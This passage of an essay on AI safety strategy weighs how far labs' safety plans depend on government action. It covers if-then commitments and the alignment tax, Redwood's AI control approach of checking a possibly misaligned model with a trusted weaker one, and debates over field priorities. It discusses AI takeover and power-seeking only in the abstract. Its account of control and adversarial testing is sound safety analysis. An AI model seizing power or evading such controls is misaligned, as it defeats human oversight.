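His answer was an escape clause, like the one METR had suggested, that would apply if someone who ignored the commitments came close to building more capable models. Because of this clause, commitments made without a government hold only until a serious competitor declines to join, which is likely to happen early in a race between several labs.

The table below grades each plan. Where the plan changes with circumstances, the grade does too.

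| Plan | Government action | What it supplies | Dependence | Basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's core views (March 2023) | Stop dangerous development if alignment proves unsolvable | Time and enforcement | Necessary in the pessimistic case, helpful otherwise | In that case Anthropic's task is to raise the alarm so that institutions can act |
| Karnofsky's playbook (2023) | Turn voluntary standards into law and enforce them abroad | Time and enforcement | Helpful | Each of the four kinds of work can improve the odds by itself |
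| OpenAI's Superalignment plan (July 2023) | Unspecified new institutions | Nothing that the research needs | None | The team would build an automated researcher with the company's own computing power |
| Safety cases (2024) | Review the argument and refuse bad ones | A judge | Necessary for a developer that would rather not stop | Without an outside judge, the developer decides whether its own case is good enough |
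| If-then commitments (2024) | Apply the commitments to every developer | Enforcement | Necessary | The escape clause releases a company when others do not hold back |
| Bowman's checklist (September 2024) | Take over the largest decisions at the end | A decision-maker with public authority | Helpful | The lab does all the listed work before that stage |
| Interpretability, oversight and control research | None | Nothing | None | Researchers need only a model and computing power |

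The labs' plans relied on governments to make competitors act on the research results, or to make the company itself act on them when it wanted to continue. Apart from a passing remark by OpenAI about institutions, none of the plans relied on a government for the research itself.

### Work that needed no government

Interpretability is the clearest example of alignment research that doesn't depend on government action, since researchers can examine a model whether or not a law requires it. They can also develop oversight methods without government help, such as having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, or breaking a task into pieces small enough for people to check. The same is true of adversarial training, in which researchers confront a model with situations designed to tempt it into misbehaving. In 2023 Karnofsky hoped that modest progress on adversarial training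 might produce systems that cannot tell a fake opportunity to seize power from a real one.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, developed another approach called AI control. Its researchers assume that a model may be misaligned and look for ways to use it safely anyway, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model check its work. This approach suits a world without regulation because a company can adopt it while still unsure whether its model is aligned.

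But developers also have to use a safety method, and using it may require money or computing power, or slow them down. Alignment researchers call this burden the alignment tax. The large success in alignment research that Karnofsky described was a method with a low alignment tax. The formula for the effect of a rule on defiant developers also applies to this tax. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, a method that uses 10% of a lab's computing power sets the lab back about four weeks. A method that uses 20% sets it back two months, and one that uses half sets it back six.

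A lab with a three-month lead could therefore use the first two without being overtaken, but not the third. This is only a rough guide, because it treats the whole race as a matter of computing power. Methods that slow developers only a little can spread without any law. Those that slow them a lot need a developer that is far ahead, an agreement that competitors keep, or a government that requires everyone to use them. Since nobody knows how much aligning very capable systems will slow development, nobody can say with confidence that alignment research is independent of politics, even when the researchers have no contact with politicians.

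### Plans rewritten for weak political will

By January 2025 some researchers had stopped assuming that anyone would make labs sacrifice much for safety. That month Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, wrote an essay about a lab where only ten people care about misalignment. He contrasted three situations. In the first, developers have to produce something like a convincing safety case before they go ahead. In the second, a reasonable developer is rushing because of competition and takes the precautions it can under that pressure. In the third, the developer is rushing and not very concerned, and a handful of employees do what they can with a small budget and little authority.

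Those employees could use only measures that need little computing power and do not annoy their colleagues. Shlegeris thought that people outside the labs should therefore work out in advance which of these measures reduce the risk most. This way of preparing makes sense for a researcher who expects no licensing authority and doubts that the government or the company's leaders will insist on much.

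Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, included political will as one of several factors in his account of how to make advanced AI safe. In essays from early 2025 he distinguished progress on safety techniques, the ability to evaluate risks, and capability restraint, meaning the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it. He wanted researchers to use AI systems to strengthen all three. That works best while the systems are capable enough to help a great deal but not yet capable enough to take over, and restraint would prolong that period. A single company can restrain itself and several can agree to slow down, but only a government can compel a company that refuses.

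In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, set out separate plans for different amounts of political will.

| Plan | Political situation | Approximate time for safety work | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement ends most of the race | Ten years | The leading states |
| B | No such agreement, but the US government treats the lead of American companies as a top security priority | One to three years | One government |
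| C | Little government help, but the leading company will spend its lead on safety | Two to nine months | One company's leadership |
| D | The leading company will not spend its lead, though ten to thirty of its employees take the risk seriously | Very little | Those employees |

Plan A resembles the treaty that Miotti and others had wanted, and Plan D is close to Shlegeris's ten-person scenario. By the arithmetic above, a company in Plan C with a six-month lead could give up half its computing power, but doing so would use up the lead. Under Plan A, researchers could accept almost any slowdown for safety and could wait for slow basic science. The choice of research therefore depends on what someone expects governments to do. Someone who expects Plan D should work on monitoring that takes few resources, while someone who expects Plan A has more reason to work on a deep theory of how models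 form goals.

Greenblatt's approach has an advantage over the plans of 2023 because it gives readers something to do in each political scenario. In the earlier plans, political success or failure was mostly a single turning point, and a lab that had prepared only for strong regulation would have had little ready when that regulation failed to arrive.

In 2023, Karnofsky hoped that if companies agreed on an ambitious standard, governments would be more likely to adopt it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he put more weight on a less ambitious route, in which companies keep adding measures that do not slow them down and regulators gradually make those measures compulsory. Governments would then mostly force laggards to catch up with the better companies. That helps with measures that take little time or money, but it does little for more demanding ones, which no company will adopt first.

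David Dalrymple, a researcher who posts as davidad, drew a more radical conclusion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes him as writing that voluntary slowdowns had been "a nice idea in 2024", when they might still have been small steps towards an international agreement. He no longer considered that plausible, and argued that racing was now the best way to make things go well for most people alive. Bowman endorsed the part about voluntary commitments.

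One objection to all of these revisions is that if everyone in the field plans for weak political will, fewer people will try to increase it. I.M.J. McInnis, another commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, told Anthropic that political will was not "a totally exogenous oh-well thing". McInnis wanted Dario Amodei to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable, and to stop disparaging the idea in his essays. Karnofsky replied to a similar complaint that he did not think a race was inevitable, but that what Anthropic could do about it would depend heavily on circumstances. He also thought that measures unrelated to slowing down could reduce the risk considerably.

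Both can be partly right. A researcher with no political talent loses little by preparing for Plan D, but what the head of a leading lab says in public affects which plan becomes possible.

### How much of the field worked on the conditional approach?

The labs' plans show what their writers relied on, while Habryka's complaint was about people outside the labs. He said that about 60% of the field's talent and money had moved to the conditional approach, and that METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models, had become the most prestigious places to work in AI safety. He called the whole effort a huge waste of resources and wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "If-then commitments are dead."

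Habryka had some basis for this, having evaluated grants to both organisations and talked with people who were thinking of joining them. The case for scaling policies seemed central in those conversations. He also remembered evaluations becoming fashionable at about the same time as the policies, though he was not very confident of the timing. He presented the 60% as his impression.

He also overstated the plan's failure when he wrote that no company or country had signed on. Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic with similar frameworks. His claim is easier to defend if he meant commitments that would actually make someone stop.

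One participant, whose name is missing from the available copy of the thread, replied that Habryka had exaggerated the share. The participant said that a lot of work, including Redwood's, had gone into reducing misalignment or understanding it better, and that METR and Apollo had moved away from the conditional strategy at least a year earlier. Habryka agreed that other people had kept doing different things, but thought that few organisations outside the labs studied misalignment.

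Beth Barnes, METR's founder, described the organisation's broader purpose as keeping the world from being taken by surprise. That requires a trustworthy body, independent of the companies, that can keep assessing how dangerous current AI systems are. METR tries to be "boring and neutral" and to explain rather than persuade. It could also review companies' safety measures and find problems they had missed, or help ensure that alarming incidents became public. Barnes believed this had always been METR's aim, but admitted that her memory was not great and that she might once have emphasised conditional commitments more.

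Her account does not refute Habryka's, because an organisation can have several purposes while most of its recruits come for one of them. But her account does mean that the work kept much of its value after the commitments weakened. Habryka himself was glad that, when people joined, they had considered how things would go if the plan failed.

The closest thing to staffing data in the argument came from a dispute over METR's employees. Barnes wrote that only two or three of them had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another participant named fourteen people from the staff list, including Barnes, who had been around the field for years. Barnes went through the names and said that several had been students, some had worked on policy or in grantmaking, and a few did count, though she did not think most of these were central examples. She also named someone the other participant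 had missed.

For comparison, she listed thirty people at Anthropic who had spent years on technical safety at other labs, nonprofits or universities, and guessed that she was wrong about two of them. She thought there were probably about thirty more she was less sure of. The participant who had compiled the METR list still thought Barnes's first claim was overstated, partly because people without a technical background matter too. Habryka agreed about talent, and considered communicators and organisers more valuable than additional technical researchers.

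METR hired few experienced technical researchers from elsewhere, while Anthropic hired many. Habryka accepted that Anthropic and OpenAI had absorbed more people than METR, but argued that many of them went there to work on scaling policies and similar commitments. He believed that almost half of all safety talent worked at Anthropic and that most safety work there in 2024 and 2025 was organised around its scaling policy. Karnofsky, who had worked on that policy full-time, said this didn't sound "remotely right". He said the policy had given a lot of safety work a framework, but the work would have made sense without it.

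Habryka then conceded that he had overstated the ratios, and estimated that the policy had driven 15–20% of Anthropic's work. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier figure of 60% for the field. If half the field works at Anthropic, 15–20% of Anthropic's work is only 7.5–10% of the field's. To reach 60%, practically everyone outside Anthropic would have had to work on the conditional approach too, and Habryka had already agreed that they did not. He may have been leaving the labs out of the 60%, or counting evaluations that had little to do with the policy, but either way the figure can't be right for the whole field.

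In a similar exchange earlier, a defender of conditional pauses told a critic that many people had been drawn into building evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, but that only a handful were then working out the details of when a bad result should lead a company to pause. More people took up that work later, as the companies began to write policies.

Another reply pointed out that the UK institute was much larger than METR or Apollo. That complicates Habryka's complaint, because it means a government had set up the largest group of evaluators outside the labs, as researchers had hoped a government would. However, the institute never got the power to act on its results.

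The effect of spending the money elsewhere is even less certain. One commenter, who had campaigned for a treaty that would take effect under stated conditions, thought that public awareness and political support affected whether laws passed and that the quality of evaluations did not. The commenter argued that funders should therefore have paid for campaigns and measured how many minds each one changed, but admitted that there was no appetite for either a conditional treaty or an unconditional pause. The incidents of 2026 support the point about awareness, since Congress responded more to actual break-ins than it had to test scores. But legislators who want to block dangerous models need people who can test them, and those people learned how during the years that Habryka considers wasted.

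### Was the dependence hidden?

The people who designed if-then commitments wrote openly that the commitments needed governments. METR, Christiano and Hubinger had all said so in 2023. Karnofsky said in the thread under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that all his past writing on the subject presented the theory "as running through policy action" and generally discussed escape clauses. One participant doubted that he had been consistent and pointed to the Carnegie paper. Another skimmed the paper and agreed with Karnofsky, noting that its list of benefits does not include one company pausing by itself.

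Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had described his own views accurately, but said that Anthropic employees had never told him in conversation that their commitments held only if other companies made similar ones. He argued that if this had been the idea all along, the company could have written it into the policy. People who read the essays and people who talked with staff at parties could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the plan needed a law.

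The gap was widest over security. People often told Habryka that America had to beat China to powerful AI. When he replied that China would simply steal the weights, they disagreed, because Anthropic had committed to withstand state hackers and OpenAI would surely protect its own weights if it could. They were relying on a company's promise instead of help that only national security agencies could give. Habryka thought some people would have chosen different strategies if they had known how unrealistic the promise was. Another participant had discussed that level of security with many funders and policy people about a year earlier and had never heard them mention Anthropic's policy, but accepted that it might have played a part. The effect may have been weaker outside Habryka's circle.

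By Karnofsky's account, he had long doubted that any lab could protect its weights from states if powerful AI arrived soon. He still went along with the promise because companies could start working towards that goal, and because he expected everyone to "figure something out" if AI came quickly and no regulation had arrived to enforce the plan. The designers knew the plan lacked the government enforcement it needed, and left that problem for later.

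He does write in his 2026 post that "We can't leave this up to the companies". One commenter wished he had given the point more than a single sentence two-thirds of the way through a very long document. Another replied that Anthropic was already acting on it by supporting regulation, funding political groups that favour regulation, and trying out independent reviews. The first commenter was not satisfied, because none of those measures would oblige a company to stop training a more powerful model.
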